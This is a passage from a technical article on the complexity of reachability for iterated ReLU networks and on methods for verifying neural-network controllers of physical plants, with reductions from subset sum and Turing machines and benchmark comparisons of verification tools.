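$$s(i+1) = s(i) + u(i)A(i), \qquad u(i) \in \{0, 1\}, \qquad s(1) = 0.$$

For the list 3, 5, 6, the reachable set after three steps is $\{0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14\}$. The target 8 is reachable, since $3 + 5 = 8$, but 7 is not. If $u(i)$ can be any number between 0 and 1, the reachable set is the interval $[0, 14]$, and setting all three inputs to 1/2 gives 7.

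When the numbers are small, an algorithm can solve the problem without trying all of the roughly $10^{30}$ selections from a list of 100 numbers. Suppose that none of the numbers is larger than 1,000, so that every sum lies between 0 and 100,000. The algorithm can keep a record of the sums it can reach so far and, for each new number, add that number to every sum in the record. This is the recursion on states from the first section, and here it takes at most about ten million additions. But with 100 numbers of 30 digits each, the record may grow almost as long as the list of selections. So the problem is hard only when there are many numbers and they have many digits.

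### Moving the choices into the starting state

A ReLU network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and replaces the result with 0 if it is negative. The network's width is the number of neurons in its largest layer, and its depth is the number of layers. The network computes a continuous map that is affine on each of finitely many polyhedral regions. Conversely, every such map can be computed by a ReLU network.

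Applying the same network $N$ repeatedly gives the system

$$x(k+1) = N(x(k)).$$

The system receives no inputs along the way, so its starting point determines every later state. The reachability problem is to decide whether some point in a starting region leads into a target region.

*On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) proves that this is NP-complete for continuous piecewise affine maps with only two coordinates, if the number of steps is at most comparable to the size of the problem. The proof encodes the choices of a subset-sum problem in the digits of the starting point.

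The first coordinate holds the current position $i$ in the list and the running total. The second holds the choices as base-5 digits, with 4 for "take", 1 for "leave" and a final 1 as an end marker. For the list 3, 5, 6 and the target 8, their formulas make the first coordinate $i/8 + s/256$. The choice of 3 and 5 becomes 0.4411 in base 5, or 606/625, and the map then produces these states:

| Position | Running total | First coordinate | Second coordinate (base 5) |
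|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.4411 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.262 | 0.0411 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.406 | 0.0011 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.531 | 0.0001 |

At each step the map deletes the current digit and moves to the next position. If the digit is 4, it also adds $A(i)/256$ to the first coordinate. Totals above the target all become 9, so they can't overflow into the digits for the position. The target region is a small rectangle that contains the last state in the table.

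The construction so far works for points whose digits are all 1 or 4. But the starting region is a full rectangle, and almost all of its points have other digits somewhere. A continuous map can't jump from "leave" to "take", so somewhere between the digits 1 and 4 it has to take part of a number. These partial choices could ruin the construction, because they would make 7 reachable from 3, 5 and 6.

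Bazille and colleagues confine the partial choices to points whose current digit is 3. At these points, the map also sets the second coordinate to 0, where it stays. The target region requires a second coordinate of at least 1/625, so these points never reach it. The map also sets the second coordinate to 0 when the current digit is 0. Continuity rules this out when the digit is 2, and the map instead leaves out the current number and replaces every later digit $d$ with $4 - d$. This changes the later choices, but a point can still reach the target region only by taking or leaving each number in full. The target region is therefore reachable exactly when some selection from the list adds up to the target sum.

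The problem is also in NP, because the list of regions that the path visits is a short proof of a yes-answer. The map is affine along a fixed list of regions, so a linear program like the one in the previous section can find a suitable starting point.

### A single pass

Verifying a network is hard even for a single pass if the network can have many inputs. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, credit Katz and colleagues with showing in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The problem is NP-complete because a yes-answer also has a short proof.

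The problem is hard because ReLU networks can encode logical formulas. Suppose a formula consists of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", all of which must be true. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses is NP-complete. To encode the formula, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, "not $c$" becomes $1 - c$, "or" becomes the maximum and "and" becomes the minimum. A ReLU network can compute these, because $\max(p, q) = p + \max(0, q - p)$.

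If the formula is satisfiable, some input makes the network output 1, and otherwise the output never exceeds 1/2. The bound of 1/2 holds because rounding each input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, makes at least one clause of an unsatisfiable formula false, so each term in that clause was at most 1/2 before rounding. An algorithm that decides whether the output can exceed 3/4 would therefore also decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

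The number of affine pieces makes the problem difficult. Once we fix which neurons are active (have a positive sum), the network is affine and we can answer the question with a linear program. But 20 passes through a network of width 4 and depth 10 involve 800 neurons, which allows up to $2^{800}$ activity patterns. Many of these patterns can't occur, and practical verifiers try to rule out large groups of them at once.

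### A tape in a single number

The subset-sum construction stops after one step for each number on the list. Much longer runs become interesting if the network simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has finitely many internal states and a head that moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s. The current state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and the next state. Any computer program can run on such a machine, given enough time.

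To imitate one, a network with a few coordinates has to fit an endless tape into a single number. Binary digits are unsuitable because 0.0111... and 0.1 are the same number, and because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at the value 1/2, which a continuous map can't reproduce. Bournez and colleagues trace the remedy to a 1991 paper by Siegelmann and Sontag, who proved that recurrent neural networks can simulate every Turing machine. The number uses base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. It lies between 1/4 and 1/2 if the first digit is 1, and between 3/4 and 1 if the first digit is 3. No valid number lies in the gap between these intervals, so a continuous map can use the gap to rise from 1 to 3:

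$$\text{lead}(x) = 1 + 8\max(0,\, x - \tfrac12) - 8\max(0,\, x - \tfrac34).$$

This reads the first digit. The map $\text{shift}(x) = 4x - \text{lead}(x)$ removes it, and $(x + d)/4$ puts a new digit $d$ in front.

For example, the tape 1, 0, 1, 0, ... becomes 0.3131... in base 4, which is 13/15. Reading the first digit gives 3, and removing it leaves $52/15 - 3 = 7/15$, or 0.1313... in base 4. Reading the next digit gives 1, and removing it brings back 13/15.

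Two such numbers hold the tape, one for the part to the left of the head and one for the rest. To move the head right, the network removes a digit from the front of the right-hand number and adds the newly written digit to the front of the left-hand number. A few extra digits at the front of the right-hand number record the machine's internal state. For each combination of internal state and symbol, the step is an affine map, and the gaps leave room to join these maps continuously. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm showed in 2025 that a network of width 3 can do this exactly if it starts from a valid encoding.

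No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine ever halts. An algorithm that could decide whether an arbitrary network ever reaches the states that represent halting would solve this problem, so no such algorithm exists. This holds even with a single fixed starting point and no choice of inputs.

Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon proved in 1994 that reachability is undecidable for piecewise affine maps in two dimensions, according to *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (Ghahremani, Kelmendi and Ouaknine, 2023). In one dimension the problem is open even for maps with two pieces, if the map may jump where they meet. This two-piece problem amounts to deciding whether a program with one variable $x$ and one loop ever stops, where each pass through the loop applies one affine formula if $x$ is below a threshold and another if it isn't. Ghahremani and colleagues give an algorithm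 for two-piece maps that never send two points to the same place. Kurganskyy and Potapov had solved another special case in *Reachability problems for PAMs* (2015), in which no prime number appears in the numerator of one slope and the denominator of another.

### Starting regions full of invalid tapes

In practice, the question is usually about a region instead of a single point. Checking whether slight changes to an image can alter a network's answer, for example, requires considering every point in a box around the image. Such a box is convex, which was an obstacle to using the Turing-machine construction for verification. The valid encodings form a Cantor set of total length zero, so almost every point in the box is an invalid tape. The construction doesn't specify how the width-3 network behaves on these points. One of them might reach the target region, and the answer would then be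 yes even though the machine accepts no tape.

No ReLU network can first map every starting point in the box to a valid encoding and still allow a choice of tape. ReLU networks are continuous, and a continuous map sends a connected region to a connected region. The valid encodings form a Cantor set, whose only connected parts are single points, so the network would have to send the whole box to one encoding, and every starting point would represent the same tape. Mapping the points approximately to valid encodings works only for a few steps, because each shift multiplies errors by 4. An error of one billionth exceeds 1 after 15 shifts.

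Bournez and colleagues instead run the simulation on every point and use a fourth coordinate to flag invalid digits. The flag depends on the function

$$e(x) = \max(0,\, 1 - 4x) + \max\!\left(0,\, \tfrac12 - \left|4x - \tfrac52\right|\right),$$

which is 0 on the two valid intervals and positive everywhere else between 0 and 1. At each iteration, the network computes $e$ for the two halves of the tape, along with a similar measure for the digits that record the internal state. It replaces the fourth coordinate by the largest of these values or keeps the old value if that is larger. Only then does it simulate the machine's next move, with the third coordinate as scratch space.

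The fourth coordinate starts at 0 and never decreases, and it must be 0 in the target region, so one invalid digit permanently excludes a point. In an example from Bournez and colleagues, the left half of the tape is the number 1/8, or 0.02 in base 4. Since $e(1/8) = 1/2$, the fourth coordinate jumps to 1/2 at the first iteration, and the point can never enter the target region. The number 1/3, or 0.111... in base 4, passes every check.

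The network checks only the digits that come to the front. A tape with an invalid hundredth digit passes if the machine accepts before that digit reaches the front. This is harmless because replacing the unread digits with valid ones gives a valid tape on which the machine behaves the same way. A ReLU network could not check the whole tape at once, because the points where it outputs 0 form a finite union of polyhedra, and a Cantor set is not such a union.

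### How the time limit changes the problem

To turn a question about a machine into one about a network, Bournez and colleagues choose a starting box that fixes the initial internal state, sets the last two coordinates to 0 and leaves the tape free. Some point in the box reaches the target region exactly when the machine accepts some tape. How hard this is to decide depends on the limit on the number of iterations:

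| Limit on the number of iterations | Reachability for iterated networks of width 4 |
|---|---|
| Written in unary | NP-complete |
| Written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

Unary notation uses one mark per step, so a limit of a million steps takes a million marks. In binary it takes 20 digits, so runs can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. NEXP is the counterpart of NP for proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. It has been proved that no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NEXP-complete problem. Most researchers expect the same of NP-complete problems, but this has not been proved.

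If the starting point is fixed and the time limit is in unary, an algorithm can run the network in polynomial time. The NP-completeness in the table therefore comes from the choice of starting point. Undecidability does not depend on that choice, because without a time limit the problem is undecidable even for a single starting point.

Making the network narrow doesn't remove the difficulty. A deep enough network of width 4 can also carry out many iterations in a single pass, and Bournez and colleagues show that verifying such a pass is NP-complete. They cite a companion paper for NP-completeness at width 3. At width 1 there is a polynomial-time algorithm, and the complexity at width 2 is open. The problem is hard because repeated use of a piecewise affine rule can carry out arbitrary computations. High dimension can't be the cause, since the state in the table above has only four coordinates.

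### Systems that also receive inputs

The control systems in the definition take an input at every step, while these networks take none after the start. But a rule $f(x, u)$ may ignore $u$, so systems without inputs are special cases of systems with them. An algorithm that decided reachability for every system with inputs would also decide it for these networks, so allowing inputs can't make the general problem easier.

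A control input can make reachability easier to decide for a particular system. For example, if the controller can add any vector to the network's output, so that $x(k+1) = N(x(k)) + u(k)$, every state is reachable in one step. The effect of small inputs is harder to assess. Bazille and colleagues mention a version of their problem in which each step may deviate from the map by up to $\varepsilon$, which is the same as adding a small bounded input, and say they don't know its complexity.

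The Turing-machine construction works especially well when the inputs come from a finite list. With inputs of 1 and 3, the rule $x(k+1) = (x(k) + u(k))/4$ writes one valid digit at each step. If the system starts from a valid tape, no choice of inputs can produce an invalid one, so the construction doesn't need a flag. Bournez and colleagues note that Siegelmann and Sontag's results for networks with inputs at every step don't require a specially encoded starting point. The subset-sum construction instead stores all the inputs in the starting point.

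### Finite precision and tolerance

These constructions store an unlimited number of digits in a single coordinate, which no real computer can do. A 64-bit fixed-point number holds only 32 base-4 digits, so the simulated machine would soon run out of tape. With finite precision there are only finitely many states, so reachability is decidable.

Bazille and colleagues round each coordinate down to a multiple of $2^{-n}$ after every step. Reachability over an unlimited number of steps is still PSPACE-complete (among the hardest problems in PSPACE), even with only two coordinates. Their hardness proof uses a Turing machine that never needs more tape than its input occupies. The whole tape fits into the available digits, so rounding never changes it. The problem is in PSPACE because the rounded system is a finite graph, which the midpoint search from the first section can explore with little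 memory.

This result describes how the required computation grows with the number of digits. A computer can explore every state of a system with two 16-bit coordinates, since there are only about 4.3 billion. Finite precision also makes an exhaustive search possible in principle for larger systems, but a network whose state is 1,000 activations of 16 bits each has $2^{16{,}000}$ possible states, which is far too many to search.

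Another objection is that the constructions depend on an exact boundary. The number 0.2499 lies just outside the interval for the digit 1 and gets a flag of only 0.0004, which an engineer might treat as zero. In a tolerant version of the problem, the answer must be yes if the network can get within a distance $\delta$ of the target and no if it always stays more than $2\delta$ away. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable.

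Bournez and colleagues state that this version of the problem is still NP-complete for a single pass at width 6, with tanh, sigmoid and most other common smooth activation functions. The same holds for repeated passes when the limit on the number of passes is written in unary. Four of the six neurons carry the coordinates, and the other two approximate each ReLU operation. The results don't cover softmax or attention, which are central to transformers.

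This claim needs more caution than the exact results. The proof relies on a fixed gap between yes-instances and no-instances of the ReLU problem, which Bournez and colleagues assert without deriving in detail. It isn't obvious that the gap exists, because flags can be arbitrarily small, so a tolerance lets some invalid tapes through.

If the width isn't limited, though, the problem is NP-hard even with a tolerance. The largest output of the network for logical formulas is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1/2 if it isn't, so we can still tell the two cases apart with a tolerance of 0.1.

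The harder results don't carry over as easily. For smooth activations and a limit written in binary, the proof would need a precision of exponentially many digits or more. Bournez and colleagues leave this question open, so they don't show that a tolerant problem with very long runs is as hard as the exact one.

### How typical the hard cases are

All of these networks were built for proofs, and Bournez and colleagues say that their worst-case analysis doesn't by itself explain how verification programs behave on trained networks. But unless P equals NP, the results rule out any method that is both fast and correct for every network.

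Hardness of this kind also arises in model predictive control, a common industrial method in which the controller repeatedly solves a small optimisation problem to choose its next input. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, proves that no algorithm can always decide whether such a controller brings a linear system to rest at its target from every permitted state, even with three state variables and six inputs. The theorem is about stability instead of reachability, and its hard cases are artificial too.

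It is more useful to look for properties that the worst cases have and ordinary networks may lack. Simulating a Turing machine relies on expansion, because each shift that brings the next digit to the front multiplies small differences by 4. Bournez and colleagues believe that the problem is easier for networks that never increase the distance between two points, but they have not proved it.

Part of the effect is easy to see in a network that at least halves the distance between any two points at each step. The four-dimensional cube has a diameter of 2, so after 20 steps all its points lie within about 0.000002 of one another, close to a single fixed point. Later steps can't change the answer unless that fixed point lies on or extremely near the boundary of the target region.

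Even a network that merely never increases distances can be handled in four dimensions if some tolerance is acceptable. A grid of 100 million points, spaced 0.01 apart in each coordinate, has a point within 0.01 of every point in the cube. Since the network never increases distances, the path from any starting point stays within 0.01 of the path from some grid point. Running the network from the grid points therefore determines every other path to within 0.01.

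In high dimensions such a grid is far too large, and the problem can remain NP-hard. The output of the network for logical formulas never changes by more than the largest change in any input. Halving that output therefore gives a network that shrinks distances, and its largest output still shows whether the formula is satisfiable. Contraction limits how many steps matter, but it doesn't make a high-dimensional starting region easier to search.

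Bournez and colleagues also suggest measuring difficulty by the number of unstable neurons, which are active for some starting points in the region and inactive for others. A network with only 20 of them has at most about a million activation patterns to check. Each pattern requires one linear program, so an exact answer is feasible even if the network has thousands of other neurons.

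## A neural network controlling a physical plant

Robots, cars and aircraft can use a trained neural network as their controller. At each time step the network receives a measurement of the state and returns a control input, such as a steering command. The physical system, which engineers call the plant, then moves to its next state. For a plant with linear dynamics, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, describe a loop of the form

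$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + c + w(t), \qquad u(t) = \pi\big(C^\top x(t) + v(t)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the network, $c$ is a known constant, $w$ is a disturbance and $v$ is sensor noise.

After training, $\pi$ is fixed, so it is part of the rule $f$ and $u$ can no longer be chosen freely. The admissible inputs are the disturbances and the noise, each confined to a known box, and the initial state can lie anywhere in a given set. A typical task is to prove that the loop never enters an unsafe region and ends in a goal region after a fixed number of steps. Such proofs are especially desirable for learned controllers. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists poor performance in unfamiliar settings and vulnerability to adversarial inputs among their known weaknesses.

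A feedforward network keeps nothing from one step to the next, so the state consists only of the plant's variables, often between two and twelve numbers, even if the network has hundreds of neurons. Exact analysis is still NP-hard in general, but several methods compute outer approximations for small controllers. They differ mainly in how much information they keep about how the state, the neurons and the control are related.

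### Interval bounds

The fastest method computes a lower and an upper bound for every value the network computes. Suppose a neuron computes $z = 2x_1 - x_2$ and both inputs lie in $[0, 1]$. Then $z$ is smallest at $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ and largest at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, so it lies in $[-1, 2]$. The ReLU turns this interval into $[0, 2]$. Repeating this for every neuron takes about as much work as running the network twice, and the true values always lie within the bounds.

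The bounds can be very loose, because the method forgets that the neurons share the same inputs. A plant with one state variable and a controller with two neurons is enough to show the problem:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), \qquad u = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The control always equals $-x$, so every state goes to 0 in one step. If $x$ starts in $[-1, 1]$, interval analysis puts both neurons in $[0, 1]$ and $u$ in $[-1, 1]$. Adding the intervals for $x$ and $u$ gives $[-2, 2]$ for the next state. The interval doubles at each step and reaches $[-1024, 1024]$ after ten steps, although the actual state has been 0 since the first.

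The error comes from adding $x = 1$ to $u = 1$, when $u = 1$ only if $x = -1$. A better method for bounding the network's output wouldn't reduce it, because the bounds on $u$ are already exact. Everett and colleagues criticise some earlier methods for introducing this kind of error by bounding the control first and then applying both of its extremes at every state.

One remedy is to cut the starting interval into four equal pieces. On the piece $[0.5, 1]$, the control lies in $[-1, -0.5]$, so the next state lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The other three pieces give the same result. If the resulting interval is cut into four again at every step, the bounds halve each time instead of doubling. But cutting each axis into four produces 4,096 boxes for a plant with six state variables and almost 17 million for one with twelve.

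### Linear relaxation

A method called CROWN bounds the network's output by affine functions of its input instead of by constants. It starts with an interval $[l, u]$ for each neuron's weighted sum $z$. If $u \le 0$ or $l \ge 0$, the neuron is always inactive or always active, and needs no approximation. Otherwise it is undecided, and its output lies between two lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

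CROWN bounds an output from above by working backward from the last layer. It replaces each neuron with a positive coefficient by its upper line and each neuron with a negative coefficient by its lower line, and repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. The running time is polynomial in the size of the network.

Everett and colleagues combine these affine bounds with the plant's dynamics before they look for the extreme states. In the two-neuron example, this gives

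$$x + u \;\le\; x - \alpha x + \tfrac12(1 - x) \;=\; \left(\tfrac12 - \alpha\right)x + \tfrac12 .$$

Most of $x$ has cancelled, and setting $\alpha = 1/2$ cancels the rest. The lower bound is symmetric, so the next state lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, and the interval halves at every later step. If the slope $\alpha$ were 0 or 1, the interval would be $[-1, 1]$ at every step. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes numerically to tighten the bounds.

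In higher dimensions, the last step is to maximise an affine function over the current set of states. This is a linear program if the set is a polytope, and Everett and colleagues also give a closed-form solution that is about ten times faster. Relaxation also makes partitioning much more effective. If we cut $[-1, 1]$ at 0, both neurons are affine on each half, so the affine bounds are exact and the computed set is the point 0. For general networks, Everett and colleagues combine relaxation with partitioning, and report bounds five times tighter than those of Reach-SDP, an earlier semidefinite method, in 1/150 of the time.

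### Exact sets with one binary variable per undecided neuron

On an interval that contains 0 in its interior, the graph of the ReLU function consists of two line segments, which no single convex set can represent exactly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems With Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency*, use hybrid zonotopes instead. Besides the generators of an ordinary zonotope, whose coefficients range from −1 to 1, a hybrid zonotope has binary generators, whose coefficients must be exactly −1 or 1, and linear equations that link the coefficients:

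$$Z = \{\, c + G_c\xi_c + G_b\xi_b : \; \xi_c \in [-1,1]^{n_g},\; \xi_b \in \{-1,1\}^{n_b},\; A_c\xi_c + A_b\xi_b = b \,\}.$$

Each undecided neuron adds one binary coefficient, which selects one of the two segments, while active and inactive neurons add none. Zhang and colleagues construct the exact set of pairs $(x, \pi(x))$ by going through the network one layer at a time. For a linear plant, multiplying this set by the matrix $[A \;\, B]$ gives the exact reachable set after one step, and they can repeat this for further steps.

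This construction uses only simple matrix operations, and each neuron adds a limited amount to the description. Answering questions about the set, such as finding its largest coordinate or checking whether it meets an unsafe region, takes more computation because it requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables can take only whole-number values. In the worst case, the solver may have to consider an exponential number of combinations of these values. A network with 100 undecided neurons would contribute 500 binary variables over five steps.

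Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a ground robot with four state variables and a controller with 100 neurons. Computing the exact sets for five steps took 47.36 seconds. The method can also merge similar neurons, or replace a neuron's two segments with the triangle that encloses them, which removes its binary variable. In the forward test, merging increased the time to 62.78 seconds with a small tolerance and 70.15 seconds with a larger one, although both options should save time by giving up some accuracy. Merging left only one to thirteen neurons per step, so the extra optimisation needed to choose which neurons to merge may have taken more time than merging saved.

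A different network architecture can make exact analysis easier. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) studies networks that compute affine functions, take the minimum over each of several groups of them, and then take the maximum of those minima. It proves that the exact one-step reachable set of a linear plant can be computed in time polynomial in the size of such a network when the state dimension is fixed. For general ReLU networks, an earlier exact method can produce a number of sets that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

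Every ReLU network has an equivalent lattice network, but no polynomial-time algorithm can convert every ReLU network to lattice form unless P equals NP, because verifying narrow, deep networks is NP-complete. It therefore helps to choose the lattice form before training.

### Semidefinite programs

Quadratic inequalities can describe a ReLU neuron exactly without binary variables. If the neuron's weighted sum is $z$ and its output is $y$, the inequalities are

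$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y(z - y) \ge 0.$$

The first two constraints make the product $y(z-y)$ at most 0, and the third then forces it to be 0, so $y$ is either 0 or $z$. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) builds on earlier work that uses such constraints to bound a network's output. The method searches for nonnegative weights with which the constraints together prove that the output can't exceed some number $b$, and makes $b$ as small as possible. This is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem in which a certain matrix must have no eigenvalues of the wrong sign. The matrix has one row for each network input and each neuron, plus one for constants.

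The bound is valid, but it may not be tight even though the description of each neuron is exact, because the semidefinite program is a convex relaxation of the original nonconvex problem and can lose relations between neurons. In the two-neuron example, the inequalities for the separate neurons give $[-0.5, 0.5]$, the same interval as linear relaxation with the best slopes.

Adding products of inequalities from different neurons closes the gap. Write $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so that the next state is $s = x - p + q$. The constraints on each neuron give $p^2 = px$ and $q^2 = -qx$, and therefore

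$$s^2 = x^2 - px + qx - 2pq.$$

Both $p - x$ and $q + x$ are nonnegative, so their product is too, which gives $x^2 - px + qx \le pq$. Then $s^2 \le -pq \le 0$, so $s = 0$. A semidefinite program that includes these products gets the correct answer without splitting the interval.

Linking every pair of neurons in a large network would take too long, so Khalife and colleagues link them only within blocks, for example of up to ten neurons. The table shows how the methods compare on the two-neuron example:

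| Method | Bounds after one step | Bounds after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−2, 2] | [−4, 4] |
| Intervals, cut into four pieces at each step | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.25, 0.25] |
| Linear relaxation, slope 0 or 1 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Linear relaxation, slope 1/2 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.25, 0.25] |
| Linear relaxation, cut at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hybrid zonotope | 0 | 0 |
| Semidefinite program, separate neurons | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.25, 0.25] |
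| Semidefinite program, linked neurons | 0 | 0 |

For activation functions other than ReLU, the quadratic constraints are approximate. Khalife and colleagues fit quadratic curves to samples of tanh, then prove that each inequality holds everywhere on $[-20, 20]$. This gives nine constraints per neuron, compared with two in a standard description. The tighter description gives better bounds but makes the semidefinite program much slower to solve.

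### Several steps at once

Errors can also build up between steps, even if the analysis of the network is perfect. Suppose the closed loop rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at every step. The square $[-1, 1]^2$ becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright box around it is about 1.41 times as wide as the square. An algorithm that stores only a box after each step will then rotate this larger box. After eight steps, the true set is the original square again, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

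To avoid this, an algorithm can treat several steps as one large calculation and compute a box only at the end. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, do this for nonlinear plants with mixed-integer programs. They enclose each nonlinear function in the dynamics in a union of small polyhedra and use binary variables to select among them, so the programs contain binary variables for both the plant and the network. They divide longer horizons into runs of at most ten steps because the programs grow with every added step.

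Akinwande and colleagues also combine forward and backward analysis. They compute forward sets from the initial states for most of the horizon and backward sets from the target for the last few steps. The system is safe if the last forward set doesn't meet any of the unsafe region's backward sets and no earlier forward set meets the unsafe region. The system reaches a goal if the last forward set lies inside an inner approximation of the goal's backward set.

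Backward sets are difficult to compute because a ReLU network generally has no inverse. Akinwande and colleagues treat the earlier state as unknown, require the later state to lie in the target, and find the smallest and largest possible values of each of the earlier state's coordinates. These values define a smaller box, in which they can enclose the plant and the network more tightly. They repeat the calculation until the box barely shrinks.

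On an aircraft model with six state variables, this refinement reduced the five-step backward set of an unsafe region to a volume of 125. An earlier method returned a volume of 373,000, which is 63 per cent of the domain. Inner approximations remain hard to compute. For a goal region of volume 1 on the same model, the best method took about an hour and a half to find a box of volume 0.0007.

### Grids over the state space

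Hamilton–Jacobi methods handle nonlinear dynamics and sets of almost any shape by covering the state space with a grid. For a fixed controller, a discrete-time version assigns to each grid point $x$ the distance $d(x)$ from the unsafe region, with a negative sign inside the region. It then works backward from $V_T = d$:

$$V_t(x) = \min\Big\{\, d(x),\; \min_{w} V_{t+1}\big(f(x, w)\big) \Big\}.$$

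If $V_t(x)$ is at most 0, some sequence of disturbances leads from $x$ into the unsafe region by step $T$. If the controller is still free to choose its inputs, the calculation also maximizes over them. In continuous time, the recursion becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi partial differential equation. The next state usually falls between grid points, so the algorithm has to interpolate, and a strict proof needs a bound on the interpolation error.

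The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per axis and four bytes per cell, the grid for a plant with four variables needs 400 megabytes. Six variables need $10^{12}$ cells, or 4 terabytes, and twelve need $10^{24}$ cells, far more than any computer can store.

The size of the network matters much less. Everett and colleagues note that traditional Hamilton–Jacobi methods don't account for a network in the loop, but a program can run a trained controller at each grid point. The computing time this takes is proportional to the time needed to run the network, no matter how many of its neurons are undecided. A grid can therefore suit a large network that controls a plant with three variables, while set-based methods suit small networks and plants with more variables.

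### Tests on networks without a plant

Khalife and colleagues compared their semidefinite method with three existing tools on tanh networks with random weights. These were networks on their own, not feedback loops. Each input ranged over $[-1, 1]$, and each test averaged the results for 100 networks with two outputs. The largest networks had 40 inputs and six hidden layers of 64 neurons:

| Method | Average time | Output range compared with the new constraints |
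|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program, new constraints | 378.0 s | – |
| Semidefinite program, standard constraints | 17.6 s | 84.4% wider |
| NNV (star sets) | 22.3 s | 87.6% wider |
| α-CROWN | 21.7 s | 24.8% wider |
| CORA (zonotopes) | 0.12 s | 29.1% wider |

The times aren't directly comparable, because α-CROWN ran on a graphics processor and the other methods on a desktop computer. With 40 inputs, the new method took 1.65 seconds for two layers of 16 neurons. A network with 12 times as many neurons took about 230 times as long.

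The new method's advantage in accuracy also depends on the network. For a network with ten inputs and six layers of 16 neurons, α-CROWN's output ranges were 24.5 per cent narrower than the new method's. Khalife and colleagues also tested a trained controller with 27 inputs, four outputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The new method's bounds for this controller were on average only 1.2 per cent tighter than α-CROWN's, and took 28.5 seconds to compute instead of 3.6. Results from random networks may therefore overstate how much a controller's designer would gain from the slower method.

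The differences were larger on ACAS Xu, a standard set of ReLU networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The best semidefinite method gave an average range of 93.1 for the first output, compared with 373.3 from α-CROWN and 5,241.5 from CORA. But it took about 258 seconds per bound, and each of the five outputs needs two bounds. That is about 43 minutes of solver time per network, not counting preparatory work on the hidden layers, compared with 3.1 seconds for α-CROWN.

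The methods can also be combined. When Khalife and colleagues gave α-CROWN the bounds on individual neurons from their preparatory step, its output ranges shrank by about a third. A complete verifier such as α,β-CROWN can tighten such bounds further by dividing the problem into cases, and can reach an exact answer given enough time.

### Tests on feedback loops

Akinwande and colleagues used three plants from the benchmarks of the ARCH Competition, where developers test verification tools on shared problems. They trained controllers with half as many neurons as the competition's own, the same number and twice as many. The table shows their times for the largest controllers, with analysis in the forward direction only and with the combined method:

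| Plant | State variables | Hidden layers | Steps | Forward only | Combined, goal | Combined, unsafe region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 4 | 3 × 200 | 20 | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s |
| Car | 4 | 1 × 1,000 | 50 | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
| Aircraft orientation | 6 | 3 × 128 | 10 | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

One forward run checks both the goal and the unsafe region, while the combined method needs a separate run for each. With both runs counted, the combined method is 3.7 times as fast as the forward run for the car but takes about twice as long for the aircraft.

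The number of neurons explains little of the difference in analysis time between plants. The cart's controller has 600 neurons and the aircraft's has 384, but the cart's analysis took three seconds and the aircraft's took two hours. When the aircraft's controller grew from 32 to 128 neurons per layer, the time for forward analysis rose by only about 3 per cent. The dynamics probably matter more in these tests. The cart's equations are linear except for one small sine term, while the aircraft's contain many products of state variables.

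The initial sets are also small. The car starts in a box 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 wide in steering angle and speed. Covering a one-by-one square of starting positions, with angles and speeds that each vary by 0.1, would take 40,000 such boxes. At the combined method's speed for the largest controller, computing them all would take about a year on one machine, although larger boxes might work in some places.

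Ferlez and Shoukry made a similar comparison with lattice networks, which they adapted from the 2022 Verification of Neural Networks Competition to control linear plants. Their algorithm was up to 5,000 times as fast as NNV, and its boxes had between 0.08 and 1.42 times the area of NNV's.

The largest plant in any of these studies has 270 state variables. Everett and colleagues used it to test how linear relaxation performs in high dimension, and tested nonlinear dynamics on a separate polynomial system. The largest controllers are the car's, with 1,000 neurons in one layer, and the cart's, with 600 neurons in three layers. Both control plants with four variables. None of these studies combines a plant of hundreds of variables, strongly nonlinear dynamics and a controller with a thousand neurons.

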